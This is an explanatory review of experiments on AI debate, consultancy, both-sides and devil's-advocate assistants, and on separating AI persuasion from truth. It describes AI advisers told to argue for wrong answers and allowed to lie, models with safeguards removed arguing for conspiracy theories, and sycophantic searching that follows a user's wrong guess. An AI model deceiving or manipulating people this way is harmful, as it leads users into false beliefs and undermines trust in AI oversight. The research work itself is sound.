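Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested both formats in experiments with 507 people. They chose ten scientific and technical topics that few people know well, such as 3D-printed organs, images of black holes and mirror-image molecules. Each topic had ten subtopics, each with one true and one false statement. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the arguments for both statements.

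Participants first chose between two general statements about their topic, then between the two specific ones, and rated their confidence in the second choice from 0 to 100. Some then read a three-round debate, with up to 100 words per side in each round, while others questioned a consultant over three rounds. Both groups then chose again. A third group read a debate and then answered a question about a different subtopic, to test whether they had learned anything more general. The debaters did not know what the participants believed.

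| Format | People | Right before | Right after | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 58 | 68 |
| Debate, then a related question | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% | 53 | 57 |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 57 | 73 |

Consultancy changed more minds than debate did. In the consultancy group, 34 of the 80 participants switched answers, 16 to the true statement and 18 to the false one. In the debate group, 23 of the 92 participants switched, 19 of them to the true statement. Consultancy also raised confidence by 16 points, compared with 10 for debate, even though it did not make participants more accurate.

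### A debate about supersonic flight

One debate is about American policy in the 1970s. The true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, which constrained an existing market. The false one is that it paid for exploratory research into such flights and gave up after concluding they were not viable.

In the first round, the debater for the true statement cites Concorde, the British-French airliner that began commercial service in 1976. The debater also cites a 1973 ban on civil supersonic flight over US territory, imposed because of sonic booms. The ban kept Concorde off profitable routes across America. The opponent replies that government research had shown that reliable supersonic travel was not achievable, and adds, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist."

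Anyone who remembers Concorde can settle this at once. A consultant arguing for the false statement would have had no reason to mention the aircraft, and a judge who did not think of it would not have known to ask. A judge who had never heard of Concorde would have had a harder time, because neither debater could show a source.

The debate also has a gap that the opponent never exploited, at least in that round. By the first debater's own dates, the ban came three years before Concorde carried paying passengers, so it is odd to say that it constrained "a functioning market" in 1973. The opponent could hardly use this, because the experiment's rules made each debater argue from a general position. The debater for the false statement had to maintain throughout that nobody had built a reliable supersonic aircraft. The rule stopped the two sides from drifting into agreement, but it also made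 the false side defend something much easier to refute than the statement itself. The United States really did fund a supersonic airliner, until Congress cancelled it in 1971, and a skilled advocate with a free hand could have built a case for the false statement out of true facts. (No outside experts checked the statements.)

Consultants worked under the same rule, so the rule doesn't explain why debate did better than consultancy. But it means debates between more careful advocates might help judges less than these did.

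### Whether debate caused the improvement

Before reading anything, the debate readers were right 41.3% of the time, ten points less than the consultancy group. Part of the reason is that 60% of the consultancy group held the correct general belief at the start, compared with 51% of the debate readers. Starting lower gave the debate readers more room to improve. If they had tossed coins for their second answers, they would have risen to about 50% without learning anything. With only 92 people, their final score of 57.6% is not clearly better than coin-tossing. Chance could also explain the gap between that score and the consultancy group's 48.8%.

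The individual changes are more convincing. People tossing coins would abandon right answers as readily as wrong ones. Among the debate readers, 19 of the 54 who started out wrong switched, but only 4 of the 38 who started out right did. In the consultancy group, 16 of the 39 who were wrong switched, and so did 18 of the 41 who were right. This comparison allows for the different starting points, and it suggests that the debates did pull people towards the truth. (A later section uses the same counts to score AI help in general.)

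Other differences between the groups could still have contributed. For example, participants earned an average of £16.93 an hour for judging debates and £11.48 for the consultancy, and better-paid judges may have read more carefully.

The evidence that people learned something general is weak. The group that answered a related question scored 58.4% afterwards, which could be luck, since the margin of error runs from 49% to 67%. Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit carried over, because this score is close to the 57.6% for the subtopic people had read about. But the true difference between the two scores could be as much as 15 points in one direction or 13 in the other. Participants also answered different questions before and after, so the rise from 50.6% may be partly because the later questions were easier.

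### Votes and discussions among judges

The highest accuracy came from combining several people's answers. Carro and colleagues sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and worked out how each group would have voted. With votes weighted by confidence, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. With equal votes, it rose from 43.1% to 62.5%. Weighting made a net two more groups correct both before and after the debate, so it did not increase the gain.

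Part of that gain is arithmetic. If three people each have a probability *p* of being right, independently of one another, the majority is right with probability

3*p*² − 2*p*³.

If each member is right 57.6% of the time, the vote is right 61% of the time, but if each is right 41.3% of the time, the vote is right only 37% of the time. Voting makes a group more accurate than its members when they are right more than half the time, and less accurate when they are right less than half the time. So when the members' accuracy rises from below 50% to above it, the group's accuracy rises by more. If the voters had all read the same one-sided letter, voting would make their shared error more likely to win.

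After a debate, judges' confidence was some guide to whether they were right. Judges who were at least 75% confident were right 74% of the time, compared with about 61% for all judges in that analysis. But confidence could easily become misleading when nobody argues back, as its 16-point rise after consultancy shows.

In another experiment, discussing a debate did not make people more accurate. After reading the debate, 127 people discussed it in small groups for three to ten minutes. They were right 63.0% of the time before the discussion and 62.2% after, though their confidence rose by another five points. Discussion helped far more with Mercier and Sperber's card puzzle, but a player can demonstrate which cards to turn over, while nobody in these groups could demonstrate what American aviation policy had been.

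Carro and colleagues also found signs that wrong positions can win over a group, but only in panels of AI judges, each told to start from a true or a false general belief. In three-member panels of copies of Claude Sonnet 4, outnumbered judges who had started from the true belief gave up the correct answer 26% of the time, while those who had started from the false belief switched to it 18% of the time. That gap may be chance, and it ran the other way in panels that mixed models from different companies, so it is better evidence of what happens when all the judges share the same weaknesses than of a natural advantage for falsehood. Requiring panels to reach consensus did clearer damage, cutting accuracy from 93% to 82% when most members had started from the true belief.

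### AI models judging the same debates

Developers can't pay people to judge every debate during training, so AI models would do much of the judging. Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to several models. Without any instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after debate, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. Claude Sonnet 4 also did worse after consultancy, falling from 84.4% to 76.6%. Changes in the three other commercial models were small.

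These models could already answer most of the questions correctly, so the debates had little room to improve their accuracy and could turn some right answers into wrong ones. Small open models had a more basic problem. Gemma-3-4B's accuracy fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, mostly because it favoured whichever argument came first. It was right 68% of the time when the true side opened and 27% when the false side did. All these judges are well behind current models, which may weigh arguments better but will also be able to answer more of the questions without a debate.

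The models' scores before the debates are a problem for anyone who hopes to offer debate to ordinary users. On the same kind of question, an older model answering directly was right about 85% of the time, while people who had read a debate were right 58% of the time. Nobody in the human experiments could ask Claude Opus 4.5 for its own answer, but someone who did, and believed it, would very probably have been right more often than every group of judges in the study. Debate is useful only where people can't safely trust the model's answer, either because it may be mistaken or because somebody has told the model which side to take.

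### Earlier experiments, with and without a hidden text

The first tests found no benefit. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, gave people 90 seconds with a long story and a question about it. Selected extracts from the story improved their answers, but adding arguments for a right and a wrong answer did not improve them further. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) added counter-arguments, and people were right 72% of the time with all the arguments and 75% with the extracts alone. Michael and colleagues then hid the story from the judges but let the debaters, mostly members of a university debating team, quote from it. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. When GPT-4 argued instead of people, judges were about equally accurate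 in the two formats. In a similar set-up with newer models, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, reported that human judges were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% with no help.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) used only AI judges, on nine kinds of task including mathematics and logic. Debate beat consultancy throughout, but it clearly beat having the judge answer unaided only when the debaters had a text the judge lacked. Even then, most judges did better if they could read the text themselves. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on claims about COVID-19, with human judges who already held differing views. Carro and colleagues report that these judges started from a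 higher level than the human judges in their own study and gained less.

### What the successful debates had in common

Debate has worked best where the debaters knew something the judge didn't and could prove parts of it. In the experiments by Michael, Khan and their colleagues, software confirmed that each quotation came from the story, so debaters could choose misleading extracts but could not invent them. Khan and colleagues expect debate to fail without some such verification, because the debater with the wrong answer could make up an alternative story that the judge couldn't check. Parrish and colleagues' extracts gave judges genuine text without any debate, which may be why adding arguments didn't help.

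The debaters also have to be good enough to find the decisive evidence. GPT-4 quoted less of the story than people did and often repeated itself. In 46% of the human debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had overlooked important evidence, and more skill should reduce that share. Skill has the opposite effect in consultancy, where 52% of the mistakes came from judges failing to get key evidence out of a consultant who was hiding it. Khan and colleagues found the same contrast with AI judges. As the models became more persuasive, accuracy rose in debates, where each model faced an equally able opponent, and fell in consultancies, where there was no opponent.

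For debate to help, judges must be able to follow the arguments but not already know the answer. Very weak models learned little from judging debates, and strong ones had little left to learn. Carro and colleagues report that *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found a benefit only where the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their own human judges fit this condition because they knew far less about the topics than Claude did, which may be why they gained without a hidden text or checked quotations.

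Refutation, which is central to the original theory, has so far improved judges' accuracy surprisingly little. Kenton and colleagues cut their debates from three rounds to one, which left the debaters no chance to answer each other, and judges did about as well. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) compared debate with a "double consultancy", in which the judge reads a separate case for each side. On easier questions, the AI judge was right 73.5% of the time with one consultant, 82.2% with two and 82.5% with a debate. On harder ones, the figures were 56.7%, 62.0% and 65.7%. Most of the improvement came from seeing a second case, though refutation may matter more as questions get harder.

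Debate's advantage also comes partly from being compared with a consultant who argues for the wrong answer half the time, and is therefore much less reliable than an assistant that can choose its answer. Kenton and colleagues also tested the free-choice situation by looking only at cases where the consultant argued for the answer it would have given itself. That answer was right 84% of the time on questions without a hidden text, and judges tended to believe the consultant whether it was right or wrong. With an opponent present, judges were slightly less accurate when the model's choice was right and much more accurate when it was wrong.

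Whether that trade is worth making depends on how often the model is right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that users accept 95% of a lone assistant's answers, right or wrong. With an opponent present, they accept 85% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones. If the assistant is right with probability *a*, users are better off with the opponent when

0.85*a* + 0.5(1 − *a*) > 0.95*a* + 0.05(1 − *a*),

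which means when *a* is below about 82%. For everyday factual questions to a current model, the opponent would probably do more harm than good. When a user has supplied the conclusion, the assistant argues for it whether or not it is true, and the case for an opponent is much stronger.

### What would have to change for an ordinary user

All the judges in these experiments had to find the right answer, and many earned money or a better ranking for doing so. The resident, by contrast, asked for a letter about short-term rentals. An assistant that staged a debate instead would be answering a question she had not asked, and she could still copy only the side she liked.

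She would also have to read both halves to the end. Carro and colleagues' debates were only about 600 words long, but even motivated judges cut debates short. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, a third of the mistaken verdicts in debates came from judges who stopped after one round or as soon as they had changed their minds, before the other side could reply.

The hardest condition to meet is that the judge has not already picked a side. Michael and colleagues used fictional stories on which judges had no opinion, and Carro and colleagues chose topics on which people's beliefs were likely to be weak. Even so, among debate readers who began with the wrong general belief, the share choosing the true statement rose only from 20% to 44%, so most still chose the false one. Among those who began with the right belief, the share rose from 62% to 70%. Rathje and colleagues found that on a subject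 such as gun control, people rated a chatbot that challenged them as biased and preferred the one that agreed. The same reaction could lead judges to dismiss the side of a debate they disagree with. Interfaces that show both sides without a contest, which the next section covers, face this problem too.

The councillor is a better candidate because he has to vote, he may not have decided, and others will hold him to account if rents keep rising. An assistant could write him a case for the café owners as long and as skilful as the resident's letter, then let each side answer the other. But a housing policy has no hidden text that contains the answer. The closest equivalent to a checked quotation would be a figure from the town's own records, such as the number of homes that have become holiday flats, and one of the advocates would have to find it and show him its source.

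## Showing users the case for both sides

*Steelmanning* means stating an opposing position in its strongest form before judging it. A debate between AI systems does this for both answers and adds rebuttals, but judges seem to benefit mostly from seeing a second case. An assistant could therefore do something simpler, such as showing the resident the best cases for and against a ban on short-term rentals before she asks anything. It could instead object to whatever she says, or do the reading for her with instructions to look for evidence against her guess before it answers.

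### Considering the opposite

All three designs draw on an idea much older than chatbots. In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) found that people judged research on the death penalty more evenly when they imagined each study with the opposite result, but not when they tried to be objective.

Stafford (2017) reports in *How to overcome bias* that people who imagined the opposite result also did not become more extreme in their views. Stafford concludes that people were already willing to be fair and needed a method. It may also have helped that the instruction was specific, since a reader can follow it without first noticing her own bias.

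A second experiment, on how people test their impressions of someone's personality, had a similar result. In both experiments, Lord and colleagues also tried materials that brought the opposite possibility to mind without telling people to consider it, and these too worked better than an appeal to fairness. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer found that experts can benefit as well, since a suggested number influenced their estimates less when they listed reasons why it was wrong.

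In these experiments, somebody else supplied the prompt at the right moment. Kenyon and Beaulac, quoted by Peloghitis and Smith, are much more pessimistic about methods that people have to learn and then remember to use alone. They think such methods are unlikely to reduce most biases by much. This is a good reason to build the prompt into an assistant. But the experts came up with the opposing reasons themselves, and if an assistant writes those reasons, users only have to read them.

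### An argument for each answer

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested whether reading both cases helps people use an AI that is usually, but not always, right. They gave each of 192 people four questions, each with two possible answers. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language, so few participants could rely on what they already knew.

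Participants first guessed an answer and said how sure they were. Half then read two AI-written arguments, one for each answer. After that, everyone questioned GPT-3.5 freely and gave a final answer. The researchers had picked each person's four questions so that the model, when asked directly, got exactly three right.

People were right 55% of the time at the start. After the conversation, those who had read both arguments were right 73% of the time, and those who had not were right 69% of the time. The planned analyses showed no overall benefit from the arguments, and chance could easily explain the four-point gap. Anyone who had copied the model's answers would have scored 75%.

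Reading the arguments did make people clearly more accurate on the questions that the model got wrong. This result was exploratory but statistically strong. Those questions were only a quarter of the total, so even a large improvement on them hardly changes the average. If the whole four-point gap in the average came from those questions, the gap on them would be about 16 points.

People who read both arguments also relied on the model less. Given the average shift in each group, someone who started at even odds would have ended up 74% sure of the model's answer after reading the arguments, and 83% sure without them. But the people who read the arguments gave less accurate probabilities overall. Their Brier score, the average squared gap between stated probabilities and the truth, was 0.376, compared with 0.329 for the others (lower is better). Recchia and colleagues point out that confidently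 deferring to the model improves accuracy when the model is right three times in four. It would help much less with an assistant that argues for whatever answer the user has picked.

Participants overcame a wrong answer from the model in 72 of 192 cases. In 40 of these, they caught the model contradicting itself, pieced the answer together from several replies, or did both. In another 20, the model supported the right answer during the conversation, although it had given the wrong one earlier. Newer models probably contradict themselves less, which would leave users with fewer such clues.

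### Checking an answer after seeing it

A second experiment by Recchia and colleagues suggests that people struggle to examine an answer fairly after reading an AI's argument for it. They paid 106 freelancers to work through 48 questions each. The freelancers read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes checking the answer online. Half also received an AI-written list of things to look up.

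The list did not help, as people with it were right 73% of the time and people without it 74%. Both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when the answer was wrong and they could earn $15 for each correct answer.

One question shows how this could happen. It asked which of two Lojban sentences better translated "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." Both began with the same words for "At the funeral, I". GPT-4's answer explained those words, and the list included a suggestion to verify them. Someone who did so would find that GPT-4 was right about them and might trust it more, but this finding doesn't favor either translation, because the words appear in both.

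Ten other people researched the same questions without AI. They were also right 73% of the time on average, but their scores varied far more. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, while two others scored only 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to prove much, but seeing answers from GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time, seems to have moved both good and bad researchers closer to its score.

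These results favour showing both cases before the assistant commits to an answer, but Recchia and colleagues did not compare the two orders directly.

### An AI with the job of objecting

Committees sometimes appoint a member as devil's advocate to test the prevailing view by arguing against it. The role is uncomfortable for people, who risk their standing in the group in a way an AI does not. Colleagues can also tell when the person playing it doesn't believe what they are saying.

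In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) put 350 people into 120 small groups. The groups predicted whether real criminal defendants would reoffend within two years, with advice from a prediction program. In most groups, a separate model, GPT-3.5, acted as devil's advocate and challenged either the majority's first opinion or the program's advice. In some of these groups it made three short criticisms at the start, and in others it kept replying throughout the discussion.

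Of these four designs, only the one that kept replying and challenged the program made groups more accurate than groups with no objector. The evidence is weak (p = 0.047). If none of the designs worked and the four comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one result this good would still be about 18%.

The improvement also came mostly in cases where it was least needed. Chiang and colleagues had deliberately left Black defendants with few previous crimes out of the program's training data, and the program was right about only 37.5% of such defendants in the experiment. The objector made no reliable difference in those cases. It was given the program's predictions but no information about how the program had been trained, so nothing prompted it to object more strongly there.

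Participants sometimes found the objector tiresome. When it repeated itself, one group decided to "let the devil dance by its own", and others mocked it for asking about facts not in the file. A stricter prompt might avoid some of this. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), for example, prompts the AI to name the group's current favourite among several candidates and argue for a rival in at most 75 words, without inventing facts.

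An AI can also voice objections that people are afraid to make. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026), GPT-4o either produced its own counterarguments to the majority or presented a low-status member's private objection as its own. The atmosphere improved when GPT-4o made its own counterarguments, but people often felt less safe and less satisfied when it relayed a member's objections, even though the member stayed anonymous.

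For a single user, an objector changes more minds than a balanced assistant does. Song had 83 people discuss whether economic growth helps to protect the environment. After talking with a chatbot that always disagreed, 59% changed their stance or became unsure, compared with 31% after a chatbot that gave an argument for each side. But 33% did so after a chatbot that always agreed with them, so the balanced arguments may have had no effect at all. People trusted the balanced chatbot more than the one that disagreed. The question has no agreed answer, so a change of stance was not necessarily an improvement. (In the rule-guessing game, which did have an answer, examples chosen to contradict a guess helped much less than random ones.)

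### Telling an AI to look for contrary evidence

If a user tells an assistant what she expects to find, its search for evidence can go wrong before it starts writing. To measure this, Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, built 200 small collections of invented documents. One collection is about who wrote the "Tannerholt Meridian Tables". Three firsthand records name the right author and three later records name a wrong one, so an agent that reads both kinds has grounds for choosing between them.

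Each model answered every question with and without a wrong suggestion from the user, such as "I believe the answer is Maren Corvane, but I'm not sure — can you check?" The model could make up to eight searches or document openings in total. The wrong suggestion lowered accuracy by 43.5 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Luna, the faster of two OpenAI models in the study. Three Claude models (Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5) showed no detectable loss, but the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 15.2 points.

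The models that lost accuracy did so in different ways. The OpenAI models often failed to find the contrary documents. After the suggestion, 79% of Luna's searches contained the wrong author's name, up from 14%, and the search tool returned documents that matched that name. Qwen3-Next usually found contrary documents but opened them less often. GLM-5, MiniMax M2.5 and Haiku mostly opened them and still gave wrong answers.

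A correct suggestion raised Luna's accuracy by 30.5 points. On these figures, telling Luna your guess improves its accuracy on average if the guess is right more than about 59% of the time (43.5 ÷ 74). Xiao and Yu can't tell how much of the effect is confirmation bias and how much is sycophancy or reasonable trust in the user.

They then tried two extra instructions on six of the models. One told the model to search for evidence against its leading hypothesis before answering. The other told it to read at least one source for each candidate answer it had seen. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points. The last two columns compare each instruction with giving the model the same wrong suggestion but no extra instruction.

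| Model | Effect of wrong suggestion | Seek contrary evidence | Read both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −43.5 | +30.0 | +16.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −42.0 | +40.0 | +21.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | −34.0 | +23.0 | +1.5 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | −21.5 | −10.5 | −12.5 |
| GLM-5 | −21.2 | +30.1 | +11.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +1.0 | −1.0 | −2.0 |

The small changes for Sonnet 4.6 and the 1.5 points for Qwen3-Next could be chance. Seeking contrary evidence restored nearly all of Sol's lost accuracy and most of Luna's. Reading both sides helped Sol and Luna about half as much, probably because a model can't read a source for a candidate its searches never found.

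MiniMax became less accurate with both instructions, even though it opened contrary documents 7 points more often when told to look for them. GLM-5's accuracy rose 30 points with the same instruction, though it opened hardly any more of them. Evidently, access to the other side's evidence doesn't guarantee that a model will weigh it well. Xiao and Yu call these tests exploratory, and all the documents were only a sentence or two long.

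Similar prompts had mixed effects on models playing Wason's number game. *Failing to Falsify* tried two prompts. One told the model to take a property of its last triple and test a triple with the opposite property. The other told it to look for two complementary rules, like the "DAX" and "MED" rules that helped human players. In six models that reasoned at length before answering, the prompts raised the average success rate from 42% to about 56%. In five that answered directly, testing opposites raised it from 19% to 25%, but looking for two rules lowered it to 13%.

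Xiao and Yu also found that the order of evidence matters when an agent has to search for it. When a document supporting the wrong answer came first in the search results, ahead of one supporting the right answer, nine of the ten models were detectably more likely to adopt the wrong answer, by between 8 and 66 points. When the models received all the evidence in full at the start, order had a detectable effect on only one of them. The two set-ups differed in other ways too, but this is some reason to show users both cases in full rather than put the second behind a link.

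### When one side is plainly right

*False balance* means presenting a settled question as an open debate. A user who asks whether smoking causes lung cancer and receives two polished essays of equal length may conclude that experts disagree. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites research showing that false balance erodes the public's sense of scientific consensus. It also tested how language models respond to users who are sceptical about science, and found that false balance was not the models' main failure.

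That is reassuring about what models do unprompted, but a tool that must write the best case for each side would create false balance by design. Recchia and colleagues' first experiment is a partial test of this, since every question had a right answer and half the participants read an argument for the wrong one. Their accuracy did not fall, but their stated probabilities got worse, as one would expect if a case for the wrong answer makes people doubt a source that is usually right.

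An assistant could reduce the harm by also stating how strong the evidence is on each side and what most experts think. For example, it could write the best case against the link between smoking and cancer and still tell the user that the case fails. This relies on the assistant's own judgement, so it works only if the user's instructions have not already determined that judgement. Recchia and colleagues did not test adding such information.

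### A weak opponent

An opposing case can also be too weak. Hearing a weak argument can prepare people to resist a stronger one later, as a vaccine prepares the body for an infection. Psychologists call this *inoculation*. If the assistant's case against the ban is two sentences about tourism, the resident may dismiss it and feel that she has considered the other side. She may then pay less attention when a café owner gives the council figures.

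None of the experiments on both-sides tools varied the strength of the opposing case and then presented a better one, so this objection is untested. Two results are loosely relevant. In Chiang and colleagues' experiment, groups given three short criticisms of the prediction program at the start of a discussion were slightly more likely to follow its advice when it was right, but the increase was not statistically significant, and following correct advice does no harm. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) suggests, based on conversations with 336 participants, that people with more extreme views may become more entrenched when a chatbot disagrees, while moderate people are more open to persuasion. Such entrenchment could also happen when the chatbot's arguments are strong.

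An obvious precaution is to have the same model write both cases, at the same length, before it knows which side the user prefers.

### Practising the rebuttal

People may read the other side's best arguments only to prepare rebuttals. The resident could ask for the café owners' case, draft a reply to each point, and become more certain that she is right.

Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026), in *Divergent Paths to Depolarization*, tested something close to this in a preregistered experiment with 527 Americans. Some participants defended their own view on a political issue, such as postal voting, against a chatbot that took the other side. Others wrote an essay arguing only for their own view. Those who faced the chatbot moved further towards the other side than the essay writers did, by 0.43 standard deviations, which is the opposite of what we would expect if rebutting arguments entrenched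 people. It made no detectable difference whether the chatbot treated the exchange as a debate to win or as a friendly discussion.

This is fairly good evidence against the objection, though only 58 people wrote essays, and they were split between those defending their own view and those defending the opposite one. The issues had no agreed answers, so the study measures openness, not accuracy. Participants also had to reply to a live opponent, whereas the resident would be rehearsing against a fixed text.

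Zhu and colleagues also asked some people to argue for the side they disagreed with while the chatbot opposed them. This shifted opinions less than defending their own view did. Right after the exchange, they also understood the other side's perspective less well than people who had written an essay for that side without the chatbot. A chatbot that attacks an argument while someone is still trying to understand it may get in the way. A small bonus payment improved people's understanding of the other side but did not make them feel warmer towards its supporters.

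### Whether people would use it

Participants in these experiments read the opposing case because the researchers showed it to them. Outside a laboratory, people can skip it, and they tend to prefer chatbots that agree with them. An objector can also be unpopular even when it is useful. In Chiang and colleagues' study, the groups that made the most accurate predictions had an objector, but they rated their own performance lowest and found their teammates' contributions less useful than groups without an objector did.

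Some people doubt that the effort is worthwhile. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), another test of an AI devil's advocate, one junior group member said that if the outcome would be the same, it was better to decide without the AI and "use less energy". Another junior member was glad that "it wasn't just me who had a different opinion."

People may accept balanced answers more easily than objections, judging by the trust they placed in Song's balanced chatbot. Leung and Urminsky's users also rated broader answers just as useful as narrow ones. An assistant could include the case for the other side by default, so that users would have to remove it rather than ask for it. But this might irritate people who only asked for a letter, and none of these studies measured how many ordinary users would read a second case they could ignore.

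The instruction to seek contrary evidence requires the least effort from the user, because the assistant does the extra work and she sees only the answer. Developers could build the instruction into models like Sol, after checking that it doesn't have the effect it had on MiniMax. It would do little for the resident's letter, though, because an assistant told to argue for a ban can find the contrary evidence and still leave it out.

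## Measuring whether AI help persuades or informs

An assistant that leaves out contrary evidence can still bring its user closer to the truth if she happened to pick the right side. Her confidence afterwards doesn't show whether she moved closer. To find out, researchers need questions with known answers and an AI that argues for the right answer on some and the wrong answer on others.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, ran four experiments of this kind. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and said how confident they were. One question was whether a billiard ball or a scale model of the Earth the same size is smoother. The questions were hard, and in the first two experiments people got about half right.

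Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes per question. In the first three experiments the adviser was GPT-4.5, which was told to argue for an assigned answer and allowed to lie. In the first four conversations it argued for the right answer every time, never, or (in some experiments) half the time. In the fifth it always disagreed with the participant, which showed how much influence its record had given it.

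The third experiment made this last test as hard as possible for the adviser by using, as the fifth question, the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average). The adviser therefore always argued for a wrong answer on that question. Some students, chosen at random, learned the right answer after every conversation, and the others did not. The table gives the share who switched to the wrong answer on the fifth question.

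| Adviser's record | Students who got feedback | Students who got none |
|---|---|---|
| Right four times out of four | 67% | 38% |
| Wrong four times out of four | 21% | 48% |

Students who got feedback learned whom to trust, and that trust let the reliable adviser talk two thirds of them out of something they knew. Without feedback, the adviser's record made no detectable difference, since the gap between 38% and 48% could easily be chance. In the second experiment, nobody got feedback, and the fifth question was one the student was unsure about. An adviser that had been wrong four times in a row persuaded 89% of students, compared with 90% for one that had been right four times.

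Trust seems to start high and fall only when people see the adviser fail. In the fourth experiment, with American adults recruited online, GPT-5 persuaded 83% of the people it disagreed with in their first conversation, compared with 50% for human advisers. Most people who ask a chatbot about rents or a legal claim aren't told afterwards whether its answer was right, so the students without feedback are probably the better guide to ordinary use.

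### Changing sides and changing confidence

Jones and colleagues measured persuasion in two ways. *Persuader success* is whether the participant ends up choosing the adviser's answer. *Confidence change* is how far the participant moves towards that answer on a 200-point scale from complete confidence in one option to complete confidence in the other. Someone who goes from 60% confident in A to 40% confident in B has moved 100 points, which the researchers halve to 50.

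An AI's reply can change how strongly people hold a belief without making them change sides. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) had 304 people judge factual claims and opinions before and after reading an AI's reply. Very confident replies strengthened or weakened people's beliefs but were less effective than moderately confident ones at making them change sides. A study that counted only changes of side would have underestimated the effect of the very confident replies. It would also miss a resident who favoured a ban on short-term rentals before her letter and is now certain of it.

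Both measure persuasion uplift, and either can show a large effect without any epistemic uplift. On the last question of the first experiment, participants adopted the adviser's answer 79% of the time, and their accuracy fell from 51% to 47%. The adviser argued for the correct answer with about half of them. Participants adopted its answer 76% of the time when it was right and 82% of the time when it was wrong.

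### A limited advantage for the truth

Jones and colleagues also pooled 677 conversations, from all four experiments, in which the AI disagreed with the participant and its record did not indicate whether it was right this time. The AI persuaded people 81% of the time when it was right and 71% when it was wrong.

That advantage depended on how sure people already were. In the researchers' model, it was about one percentage point among people who were 50% confident and about 17 points among people who were 90% confident, nearly all of it because people who were confidently right were harder to mislead than unsure people. People who were confidently wrong were almost as easy to correct as people who were unsure. This is only partly reassuring, because 45% of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

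Some of the advantage may also come from models not following instructions. GPT-4.5 sometimes conceded the argument, almost always when defending a falsehood, as GPT-4o did in some of the conspiracy chats. Concessions ended only 12 of the 677 conversations, but without them the overall advantage falls just short of statistical significance, though the link with confidence remains. GPT-5 never conceded in 702 conversations, so this protection may already be disappearing.

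The human advisers in the fourth experiment, who were other participants, benefited more from being right than GPT-5 did. On the last question, they succeeded 65% of the time with a true answer and 33% with a false one, compared with 78% and 63% for GPT-5. They did worst, at 26%, when they had to defend a false answer they had rejected earlier.

### Separating persuasion from truth

Two averages are enough to separate persuasive power from any advantage for the truth. Let *T* be the average shift in belief towards the side the AI argues for when that side is true, and *F* the same shift when the side is false. Then

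persuasion = (*T* + *F*) / 2

truth discrimination = (*T* − *F*) / 2.

Truth discrimination is positive if true cases move people further than false ones, and zero if the AI is equally convincing either way.

When users supply the conclusion, the result also depends on how often they pick the true side. If they do so with probability *q*, their average shift towards the truth is

*qT* − (1 − *q*)*F*,

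which is positive only when *q* is greater than *F* / (*T* + *F*). The conspiracy experiments give the following figures, treating the theories as false, so that *T* is the effect of arguing against a theory and *F* the effect of arguing for it.

| Model | *T* | *F* | Persuasion | Truth discrimination | Break-even *q* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 12.1 | 13.7 | 12.9 | −0.8 | 0.53 |
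| Accurate arguments only | 11.2 | 4.8 | 8.0 | 3.2 | 0.30 |

The −0.8 is indistinguishable from zero, because Costello and colleagues found no significant difference between the two effects used to calculate it. With that model, users would need to pick the true side slightly more than half the time to gain on average. If the model were told to use only accurate arguments, they would gain even if they picked the true side only a third of the time.

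The same shift can be written as

truth discrimination + (2*q* − 1) × persuasion.

The persuasion term is zero at *q* = 0.5. A more persuasive assistant helps above that value and does harm below it. Users who are right 70% of the time would move 4.4 points towards the truth with the model that had no safeguards and 6.4 points with the one restricted to accurate arguments. Users who are right 40% of the time would move 3.4 points away from the truth with the unrestricted model and 1.6 points towards it with the restricted one.

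Nobody knows *q* for people's real requests, and it must vary a lot between subjects. On Jones and colleagues' questions, 55% of the answers people felt surest about were correct, just above the break-even point of 53%. The researchers chose difficult questions, so *q* should be higher for most everyday matters.

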